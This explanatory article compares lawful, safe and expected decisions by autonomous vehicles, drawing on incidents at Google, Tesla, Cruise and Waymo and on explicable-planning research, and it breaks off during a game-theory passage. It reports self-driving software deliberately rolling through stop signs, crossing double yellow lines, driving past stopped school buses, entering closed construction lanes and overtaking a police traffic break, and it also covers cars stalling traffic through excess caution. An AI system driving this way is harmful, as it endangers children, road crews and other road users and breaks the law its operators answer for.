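# Autonomous vehicles: correct decisions and the decisions people expect

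## What counts as a correct decision and what counts as an expected one

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, with no human responsible for watching the road. The most familiar AVs are driverless taxis, which Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering rides in in 2020. People judge an AV's driving by whether it did the right thing and whether it did what they expected. These judgments usually agree, but an AV can startle the driver behind it without breaking any rule, or break a rule without anybody minding.

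Driver assistance is different from autonomous driving. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, steers and brakes on certain highways, but a human driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to intervene at once. This distinction affects what people can do when a vehicle surprises them. A driver who dislikes what an assistance system is doing can take the wheel, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can't, and a pedestrian has no driver to make eye contact with.

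An AV's software has three jobs. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the vehicle's surroundings, including how nearby objects are moving. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at every point along it, and picks one. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to do all three jobs.

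An AV relies on expectations before it chooses an action, when it predicts what other drivers will do. Many prediction models assume that those drivers obey the law, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). A model may predict, for instance, that a car nearing a red light will slow down. Other drivers make the same sort of guess about the AV.

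### Lawful, safe, or best by the planner's own objective

In a hypothetical case, an AV comes to an all-way stop, a type of junction common in North America where vehicles from every direction must stop before going on. The cross street is empty, there are no pedestrians, and a car follows close behind. The correct decision for the AV depends on which test is used to judge it.

One test of a correct decision is whether it is legal. California's vehicle code, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code*, requires a driver at a stop sign to stop at the limit line, before the crosswalk if there is no line, or at the entrance to the intersecting road if there is neither. This applies even when the intersection is empty, so rolling across the line at walking pace is illegal. Plenty of traffic law is less clear, and drivers and judges settle the vaguer parts by custom or discretion.

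Another test is safety, meaning that the decision leaves an acceptably low risk of harm. This test is a matter of degree. One of the 18 AV specialists interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a vehicle that accepted no risk might never move.

The last test is internal to the software. A planner scores each trajectory against an objective that its engineers wrote or trained, and the best decision by that objective is whichever trajectory scores best. Suppose the planner charges one point for each second of delay and *p* points for crossing the line without stopping. A full stop costs four seconds, a slow roll costs one. The roll then scores 1 + *p* against 4 for the stop, and the planner picks the roll whenever *p* is less than 3. (The numbers are made up, and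 real objectives have many more terms, for comfort and clearance among other things.)

A decision can easily pass one of these tests and fail another:

- **Lawful but unsafe.** Put a van on the cross street, coming too fast to stop. The AV has halted at the line and has the first turn, so it pulls out. It has followed the stop-sign rule to the letter.
- **Safe but unlawful.** The AV rolls through at walking pace with a clear view down every approach.
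- **Best by the objective but unlawful.** The same roll, chosen because the engineers set *p* at 2.
- **Lawful and safe but not best by the objective.** The AV stops and then sits at the line for eight seconds. It harms nobody, and it scores worse than a brief stop.

Parliament kept the first two tests separate. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it travels with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Both definitions concern what the vehicle is capable of over many trips in a given place and circumstances, so a vehicle can meet both and still make an unlawful or harmful decision.

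Safety is harder to separate from what people expect than from what the law requires. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for judging whether an AV is safe enough to authorise. One is to follow traffic law, another is to improve road safety for everyone, and a third is to behave predictably, which includes driving in a way that other road users understand. Under these principles, driving that baffles people counts against a vehicle's safety even if it breaks no other rule. The draft accepts that automated driving may sometimes "look and feel different to a human", but does not specify how much difference is too much.

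### What people predict and what they think right

"Expected" is ambiguous too. It can refer to what a person thinks the vehicle will do (a *predictive* expectation) or what they think it ought to do (a *normative* expectation). Someone can be quite sure that the car ahead will roll through the stop sign and still disapprove.

She would have good reason to predict this. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections and found that roughly 24% came to a full stop, nearly 71% rolled and 5.5% did not stop. These figures come from five hours of local television footage, so they don't establish a national rate. But a driver who has learned from traffic like this will expect a roll or a short stop, whatever she thinks of the law.

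People can also expect an AV to do one thing and think it should do another. Suryana and colleagues showed their specialists a video in which an AV, carrying a passenger to an important meeting, catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The researchers asked only what would happen next, but some specialists distinguished between what the AV would do and what it should do. Those who predicted that it would stay behind the cyclist mostly said that it was programmed to obey the law or that passing was risky. Only the one specialist with a background in the legal side of AVs said that it *should* stay behind. Several others thought it should cross the line and pass.

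This is thin evidence about the public. The specialists were mostly academics, and several predicted an overtake only because they imagined a human driver taking over, which assumes a different kind of car. But it does show that the same person can predict one decision and think another is right. The specialists predicted that the car behind the cyclist would obey the rule, and they thought obeying was wrong. At the stop sign, people instead predict a breach that they may think wrong.

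People can accurately predict behavior that nobody should want. *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, an article by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich in Smithsonian magazine, cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones, and Black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A Black pedestrian there may have learned to expect that cars won't yield to her, but that doesn't mean an AV should behave the same way.

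Philosophers use these terms slightly differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that in Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, "empirical expectations" are beliefs about what others will do, which makes them similar to predictive expectations. Her "normative expectations" are second-order beliefs about what *other people* think one ought to do. The sense used here, what a person herself thinks ought to happen, is called a personal normative belief. A driver at a stop sign may believe that drivers should stop fully but roll through anyway, because she is sure the driver behind her thinks stopping at an empty junction is silly. Research on norms suggests that often only the second-order belief affects behaviour.

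Predictive expectations change with experience. Someone who meets AVs every day on her commute will learn that they stop fully, and the full stops will no longer surprise her, though she may still think they waste time. Researchers call behaviour *explicable* when it matches what an observer expected, so a vehicle's behaviour can become more explicable without people liking it more.

### Who holds the expectations

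The driver behind an AV is only one of several people who expect something of it, and they don't all see the same things.

Passengers feel the car brake but may not be looking at the road. In *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of people's reactions to unexpected system behaviour in an automated vehicle, participants had another task to do during the ride. Its premise is that surprises can erode confidence and trust even when nothing critical is at stake. But the staged surprises happened inside the vehicle, so the study is only indirect evidence of how passengers react to an odd stop or swerve.

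The driver behind an AV uses its brake lights and speed to judge how hard it will slow and when it will move off. Drivers alongside it or across the junction are working out whose turn it is. These judgments depend a good deal on custom. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that human drivers follow social norms as well as legal ones, and that an AV that sticks strictly to the legal ones may confuse them. According to *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025), road users have come to expect small changes of speed as a sign that another vehicle will cooperate.

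Pedestrians and cyclists read the same signs with more at stake. One of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed noted that a pedestrian can take a car's slowing as a sign that it is yielding, or even as an invitation to cross. Local habits also matter. Another specialist remarked that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States may behave differently at pedestrian crossings without disagreeing about morality. Police officers and road workers expect a vehicle to follow their directions, even when these conflict with road signs and markings. The Department for Transport covers this in a separate draft principle, under which AVs should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials.

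These people can want opposite things at the same time. Suppose the AV has stopped at the invented stop sign, and a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, looking at her phone. If she looks up, she will take the stop as an invitation to cross and expect the AV to stay where it is. The driver behind hasn't noticed her and expects the AV to go. The passenger is late for work and thinks it *ought* to go. An officer on the far side is waving it through. Whatever the AV does, it will go against at least one person's expectations. Cyclists and drivers can also be at odds, though not always in predictable ways. In the double-yellow-line case, some of the specialists thought the cyclist might find it stressful to have a car staying behind her, so the cautious choice may please neither her nor the passenger.

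### Four combinations at one stop sign

When the junction is empty again, with no pedestrian, the case gives one example of each combination of correct or incorrect and expected or unexpected. In the table, "correct" means lawful under the stop-sign rule, and "expected" means predicted by the driver behind, who is ready for either a short stop or a slow roll.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
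| **Correct** | The AV brakes gradually, stops at the line for a moment and goes. | The AV stops at the line and stays there for eight seconds with nothing coming. |
| **Incorrect** | The AV slows to walking pace and rolls across the line. | The AV rolls across the line, then brakes to a halt in the middle of the junction. |

The long wait is awkward for engineers because it can lead to a crash even when the AV has broken no stop-sign rule. The driver behind sees the AV stop, assumes it is about to go, looks left for cross traffic and starts to move, and may then hit it. The rolling stop is awkward for regulators because it is the only breach in the table that nobody on the scene is likely to complain about.

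Any of these actions can move to a different box if the test of correctness, the person or the kind of expectation changes. If the test is safety instead of law, the rolling stop may well be correct, provided the view is clear. If the test is the planner's objective with *p* set at 2, the roll is the only correct action of the four. A pedestrian who is about to step out does not expect the roll. The driver behind expects it but may say that every car ought to stop fully, in which case the roll matches one of her expectations and violates the other. Calling a decision "correct but unexpected" therefore says very little unless all three are specified.

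### Why the trolley problem is the wrong place to look

Much of the early debate about AV ethics was about the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one. In the AV version, a car must choose whom to hit. Himmelreich arrived at Stanford's automotive research centre expecting to discuss such choices, but the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk.

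He came to think that their question was the harder one. Any car going faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, and nobody wants to travel at walking pace, so every approach to a crosswalk trades some safety for mobility. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, make the related point that AVs distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone designed them to, and that braking doesn't avoid the ethical question. Braking harder at the stop sign protects whoever is in front but increases the risk to the car behind.

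Scale is a better argument than the rarity of crashes that involve a choice of victim. A human driver decides at each crosswalk what to do, whereas an engineer's choice about crosswalks applies every day to every car that runs the software. As Himmelreich puts it in Smithsonian magazine, "Algorithms become policy." Rarity is a weaker argument than it looks because a large enough fleet may eventually have such a crash, and its software will have to do something.

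Expectations also matter more in routine driving than when a car must hit one of two people. Hardly anyone on the road has a settled idea of what a car will do in that situation, and there would be no time to act on it anyway. But everyone has an idea of what a car will do at a stop sign, and the driver behind may already have taken her foot off the brake because she expects the car ahead to move.

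## Cases where correct and expected driving came apart

In 2009 one of Google's experimental self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop. Its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely before taking its turn, but they kept creeping forward, looking for a chance to go. The car broke no law and endangered nobody. The other drivers went ahead of it because drivers assume that a car that stays at the line when its turn has come is letting them through.

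### Correct but unexpected

Google's engineers solved this by making the car edge forward when nobody gave way, which is how a person claims a turn. (The cars of those years carried test drivers who could take over, so they weren't AVs in the strict sense, but the software chose how to drive.)

In 2015 a cyclist in Austin, Texas, described another standoff, this time with a Google car at a four-way stop. He arrived just after the car and balanced on his bike without putting a foot down. The car had the right of way and started to move, but it stopped when he wobbled a few inches forward to keep his balance. He said this went on for about two minutes. Most human drivers would have seen that he was waiting for them.

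That November, a police officer in Mountain View, California, pulled over a Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped this model at 25 mph for safety, and state law allowed a vehicle of its class on that road, so the officer wrote no ticket. The car was driving legally and, at least for people in front of it, safely. The complaint of the drivers behind it was more normative than predictive, because after a few seconds they knew what the car would do but thought it should go faster.

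Google's project became Waymo in 2016, and Waymo's driverless taxis were cautious in much the same way. Delivery vans double-park all over San Francisco. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round them, but Waymos often waited behind them. Waiting is lawful and adds no risk for anyone ahead. But the driver behind a waiting Waymo can't tell whether it is about to pass, is dropping off a rider or will stay there until the van leaves. If she pulls out to pass both vehicles, she takes the risk that the Waymo avoided, with a worse view of oncoming traffic.

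The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is harder to classify. A substation fire left about 130,000 customers without electricity and traffic lights dark across much of the city. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo had designed its software to do this, and by the company's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most of those crossings were presumably both correct and expected.

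At some dark traffic lights, the software sent Waymo's remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. This extra precaution caused the trouble because so many lights were out at once that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still at junctions, and traffic backed up around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Pausing for a few seconds at a junction where the traffic lights are out is lawful and safe, if a little odd. But a car that stands in the road for minutes because of a backlog in a remote office blocks other traffic and may block a fire engine, so the long stalls are better described as failures than as correct decisions that people misunderstood. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and would adapt them to a larger fleet. It also said it would give the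 cars information about regional outages so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

### Expected but incorrect

In October 2020, Tesla began testing Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system for city streets. Tesla deliberately let the system roll through some stop signs, which is illegal. Drivers could choose a profile called "Assertive", whose on-screen description mentioned rolling stops.

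Tesla let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, but only under narrow conditions. The car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph, on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or lower. Its cameras had to have a good enough view, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

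Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Recalls of this kind seldom require a visit to a garage. The company files a notice of a safety defect and then sends out new software, which in this case disabled the rolling stops. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

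The feature broke the law, but a driver behind the car would hardly have noticed, since about seven in ten of the drivers filmed in Connecticut also rolled through stop signs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the car slowed to a crawl and went on only if the view was clear and nobody was there. NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

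Rolling through a junction that is actually empty harms nobody, but Tesla's conditions for rolling depended on what the software detected. A full stop gives the car and its driver extra time to notice a pedestrian the cameras missed. The driver was best placed to catch such a miss, but had chosen the setting and expected the car to keep rolling.

The recall amounted to an order to raise *p*, the hypothetical planner's point penalty for crossing the line without stopping, until the planner never chose to roll through.

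### Waymo's turn to assertive driving

During 2025 Waymo made its cars less cautious, a style it described as "confidently assertive". It did this because passive cars held up other traffic, and it did not think it could expand on streets as busy as San Francisco's if its cars kept doing so. People in the city noticed, for example, that a Waymo pulled away more quickly when a light turned green.

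Waymo's own example was a truck stopped in the lane on a street with a double yellow line. A car that follows the law strictly stays behind the truck until it moves. Under the new style, the car crosses the line and goes round when the other side is clear, as most human drivers would. In the table, this moves the Waymo from lawful but unexpected to expected but, strictly speaking, unlawful.

Crossing into the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck is easier to defend than Tesla's rolling stop. A full stop at an empty junction takes a few seconds, while waiting behind the truck may take ten minutes and block the whole street. Waiting is also risky if the drivers behind lose patience and start to overtake. But oncoming drivers rightly expect their lane to be clear, so the safety of breaking the rule depends on how well the car can see the road ahead.

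Waymo's new driving style helps riders, who get to work sooner in a car that drives like the taxis they are used to, but pedestrians gain nothing from that. Because Waymos used to wait until pedestrians reached the kerb, pedestrians came to expect it. A pedestrian with that expectation will be alarmed if a Waymo starts to roll while she is still in the crosswalk, even though she might not be if a human driver did the same.

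In September 2025 police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped the car but had no driver to ticket, and the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". Since July 2026 a California law has let police send the company a notice of noncompliance in such cases. Waymo defended passing the truck as a sensible choice, but it did not defend the U-turn and said it was looking into what had happened. The U-turn therefore counts as an error, although press coverage of assertive driving often mentions it. No public evidence shows that the new driving style caused it.

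### The bus that did not give way

Assertive driving only works if other people give way, and in 2016 a Google car collided with a bus that didn't. Google's engineers had recently programmed its cars to copy another human habit. On a wide road, drivers who are about to turn right tend to keep to the right-hand edge of the lane so that others can pass on the left. On 14 February, a Google car in Mountain View did this, then stopped because of sandbags around a storm drain. It let several vehicles pass, then moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph as a city bus approached from behind at about 15 mph.

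The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would slow down or stop, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and expected the same. The bus driver kept going, and the car hit the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt.

Google accepted "some responsibility", saying there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It then changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield than cars are. The car's move was an error, since moving into the path of a bus fails the safety test whatever the reason. But the error came from wrongly predicting what a human would do, and an experienced human driver made the same mistake. The bus driver evidently expected the car to wait.

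### Errors that nobody expected

Some incidents that people describe as clashes between machine logic and human expectation are just failures. The worst happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

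Pulling over after a minor crash is normally the right thing to do, and other drivers expect it. Cruise's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. But someone was under the car, so moving it was wrong by every standard except perhaps the software's own, and any human driver who knew this would have stayed still.

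California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Among other things, it accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after such a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

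Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The company had designed its software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way, even though the rule that protects children getting off the bus required it to stay stopped.

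The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its stop arm. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo knew of no collisions. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and between 5 and 17 November they sent all 3,067 affected cars a fix so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying put. The company's safety board then considered factors including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

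Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Someone who drives behind buses every day may well predict that an occasional car will go by. But hardly anyone thinks it should, and people complain about it however common it is, whereas they are more accepting of a rolling stop at an empty junction.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the agency found most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total number of incidents is not public, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

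The faulty software was on the road for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they became much rarer. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because somebody has to see or film a violation before the police can cite it. Still, any further case means the November 2025 update did not fully solve the problem.

### Closed freeway lanes

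Waymo's other long-running failure involves roadworks. When a crew closes a freeway lane with cones, the workers' lives depend on drivers staying out of it. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. Then on 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

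Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. Not recognising the zone is a perception error. If a car recognised the zone and drove in anyway to avoid another hazard, its planner ranked the dangers badly, though the choice may have been the best one by the planner's own objective. The "and/or" leaves it unclear how many cars had each fault.

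Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down whenever they might be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had strayed into a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. No one was hurt, and the cars hit nothing.

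The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break run by the California Highway Patrol. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo moved to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down spread widely.

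No sign announces a traffic break, and some human drivers have never heard of one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first, soon after he moved to California. He still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, since an officer weaving about with lights flashing presumably doesn't want to be passed. He didn't need to know the name of the manoeuvre to do this, so it is hard to excuse the Waymo because the situation was unusual. Using the shoulder to get past would have been wrong even without the police. It was an error in both law and safety, and the officers plainly didn't expect it. Hogan points out the danger to people further along, who believe the road is effectively closed.

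Three more Waymos drove into closed lanes on 9 November. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He added that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The traffic break also contributed to the order.

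The order became public on 17 November. It applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway driving everywhere else too that day, while rides on ordinary streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

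Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and cited its record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. The DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had failed to stop. Waymo's own recall documents support the DMV's view. As Rivers summarises them, they list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, for a total of 11 in 40 days. None caused a collision or an injury, perhaps partly because the cars avoid obstacles well, but road crews rely on there being no cars in closed lanes at all.

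On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and notes that each recall seems to cover the whole fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision and concerns junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

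When an officer tells a person to wait, she keeps waiting even if a truck passes between them and blocks her view, because the order still stands. The officer and the drivers in the cross traffic count on that. Waymo had finished updating its cars to handle this situation by 6 November, the day of the traffic break, before it filed the recall.

There was still no such fix for closed lanes at the end of November. For now, Waymo is dealing with the problem by keeping its cars off freeways. The DMV says it will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for a decision.

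## Why a correct decision can surprise people

A driverless car inside a coned-off lane alarms a road crew because it shouldn't be there, and a repair that keeps it out ends the alarm. Engineers face a harder problem when a car startles someone even though its logs show that it perceived the scene accurately and chose well. This can have at least five causes, which need different remedies, so an engineer who mistakes one for another may improve the wrong part of the car.

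### Different models

Much of the theory comes from automated planning, a branch of AI whose researchers write about a "robot" and a human who observes it. The robot plans using its own model of the task, which includes its abilities, the cost assigned to each action, the current state of the world and the goal. The observer judges the plan by the model she believes the robot has. The two models can differ on any of these points. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, add computing power to the list, since an observer may be unable to work out a plan as good as the robot's.

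Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, describe an autonomous car that changes lanes on a highway with a sharp, calculated move. This is the best option given how well the car senses and steers. A passenger finds the move reckless because she assumes the car drives about as well as she does, and it would be reckless if she were driving.

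To put a number on how explicable a plan is, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, assume that the observer expects whichever plan is cheapest in her model. They then measure the distance from the robot's actual plan to the nearest expected one. The simplest distance is the difference in cost, with both costs taken from the observer's model:

inexplicability of a plan = its cost to the observer − the cost of the observer's cheapest plan

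The vehicle then picks the plan with the lowest total:

total = cost to the vehicle + α × inexplicability

Engineers choose α, the weight given to people's expectations in the vehicle's decisions. When α is zero, those expectations have no effect. The higher α is, the more the vehicle will give up on its other goals to avoid surprising people.

Say that plan A is the sharp lane change and plan B a gradual one, with these invented costs:

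| | Cost to the vehicle | Cost in the passenger's model | Inexplicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** (sharp) | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| **Plan B** (gradual) | 12 | 9 | 0 |

Plan B has the passenger's lowest score, so its inexplicability is zero, and plan A's is 14 − 9 = 5. The totals are 10 + 5α for A and 12 for B, so the vehicle switches from A to B at α = 0.4. Plan B adds 2 points to the vehicle's own score and removes 5 points of inexplicability, so it is worth choosing only if the engineers value each of those 5 points at 0.4 or more.

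The car may be unable to carry out the plan the passenger thinks is best. If she imagines a plan that costs only 7 in her model, the inexplicability of A and B rises to 7 and 2. The planner still switches between them at 0.4, but now even plan B surprises her a little. A planner therefore can't simply adopt the observer's model, because the best plan in that model may be impossible or far too costly.

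The value of α also has no meaning without its distance measure. Sreedharan and his co-authors allow the penalty to be any increasing function of the distance, and in one example they use the exponential of the cost difference. In the lane-change case, that would make the penalties about 148 for A and 1 for B, and the vehicle would switch from A to B at an α of about 0.014.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car. They had 20 licensed drivers mark each of the car's actions as explicable or not, and used the answers to train a planner. On all 13 new problems, raters scored the planner's explicable plans higher than the most efficient plans. Seven of the explicable plans were less efficient, and the other six were just as efficient. Some improvements of this kind are very simple. People are baffled when a car drifts across the line and then turns on its indicator,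 but not when it signals first.

The simulation was crude, and only ten people rated the final plans. The researchers also built the observer's model largely from questions about what the car *should* do, so the scores mix normative expectations with predictive ones. They left out two of the eight questions because opinion on them was so divided. Real passengers would disagree too, and a plan that fits one passenger's expectations may seem odd to another.

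Besides cost difference, surprise can be explained by what an observer believes about the robot. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who holds several hypotheses about the robot, one of which is that she doesn't understand it at all, perhaps because it has broken down. Under that hypothesis, any behaviour is about as likely as any other.

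Suppose a driver who is 90% confident that she understands how an AV works watches it sit at an empty stop line for eight seconds. The chance of such a wait is 1% if she understands the car and 10% if she doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the probability that she doesn't understand it rises from 10% to about 53% (0.01 divided by 0.019). These numbers are invented, but they show how one odd stop can greatly reduce a person's confidence that she understands the car.

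This account agrees with the cost-difference measure when there are only two hypotheses, the lowest-cost plan is fixed, and the observer assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. Unlike cost difference, it also accounts for how many better plans the robot passed over. A slow route is more surprising when there were five faster routes than when there was only one.

An engineer can recognise a difference in models because the person is still surprised after learning all the facts. For example, a passenger who has been shown everything the car perceived still thinks the lane change was too sharp. The logs will often show that the planner considered the gradual change she expected and rejected it because it scored worse, and the engineer can look up which term in the objective was responsible.

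Changing that term may not be enough. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove in *Expectation Alignment* that sometimes no single objective will work. Their example is a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The machine can't act after pressing a switch, so an objective can reward it only for pressing one or the other. The person who writes the objective has mixed up which switch is which, so any objective that looks right to her sends the machine to the unsafe state.

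Her underlying expectation, that the machine should end up safe, is still sound. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a machine should try to work out that expectation and satisfy it, instead of looking for a single "true" objective. A car's own engineers can have the same problem, because they choose weights based on how they think the rest of the software behaves. Waymo's instruction to keep out of the way of buses became dangerous around school buses after a new release changed the cars' predictions.

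### Different information and reaction times

Planning researchers count what a robot knows as part of its model. For autonomous vehicles, that knowledge is worth treating separately, because a person who is missing a fact only needs to learn it.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined rescue robot in a damaged building and a commander outside. Both start with the same map. Once inside, the robot finds that one passage is blocked and that another, which the commander believes is on fire, is clear. Its route looks wrong to her until she learns those two facts, which make it the best route on her map too. The robot could avoid having to explain by clearing rubble from a third passage, but that is a poor plan on either map.

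An AV is often in the robot's position. It brakes for a child standing between two parked cars, but the driver behind sees only brake lights and an empty road because the AV is blocking the view of the child.

An AV and a human driver may react to a hazard at different times, even when both can see it. Suppose a ball rolls into the street 30 metres ahead of an AV travelling at 30 mph, or about 13 metres a second. If the AV starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, it has 26 metres left and can stop by slowing at about 3.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds would have only 10 metres left and would need about 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The AV brakes much more gently, but it starts 1.2 seconds earlier than the driver behind would expect from a person, and she may still have her foot on the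 accelerator.

Sometimes people have information that the car lacks. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), fog in San Francisco led self-driving cars to stop and block traffic. Fog is very common there, and other drivers kept going. A car that can't tell what is in front of it is right not to keep driving, so its decision may be correct given the information it has.

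If people are surprised because they lack information the car had, the surprise goes away when they learn what the car detected. An engineer can test this by showing them a video filmed from the seat of the driver behind, then replaying it with the car's detections drawn in. If they notice a child only in the replay, the cause was missing information, but if they saw the child the first time and were only surprised by how quickly the car reacted, the cause was reaction time. The engineer also has to check that the child was real, because braking for a patch of steam is an error.

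### Several workable conventions

An AV and another car reach an all-way stop at almost the same moment, and each can go or wait. The numbers in the table are again invented. The first in each cell is the AV's payoff, and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **AV goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **AV waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Going first is worth 2 to a vehicle, and going second is worth 1. If both vehicles wait, neither moves forward. If both go, they crash or brake hard in the middle.

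Two of the four outcomes are stable because neither side would do better by changing its choice alone. When the AV goes and the other driver waits, the AV would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and the driver would drop from 1 to −10 by going. The same holds with the roles reversed. The other two outcomes, where both wait or both go, are unstable because either side would gain by changing its choice alone.

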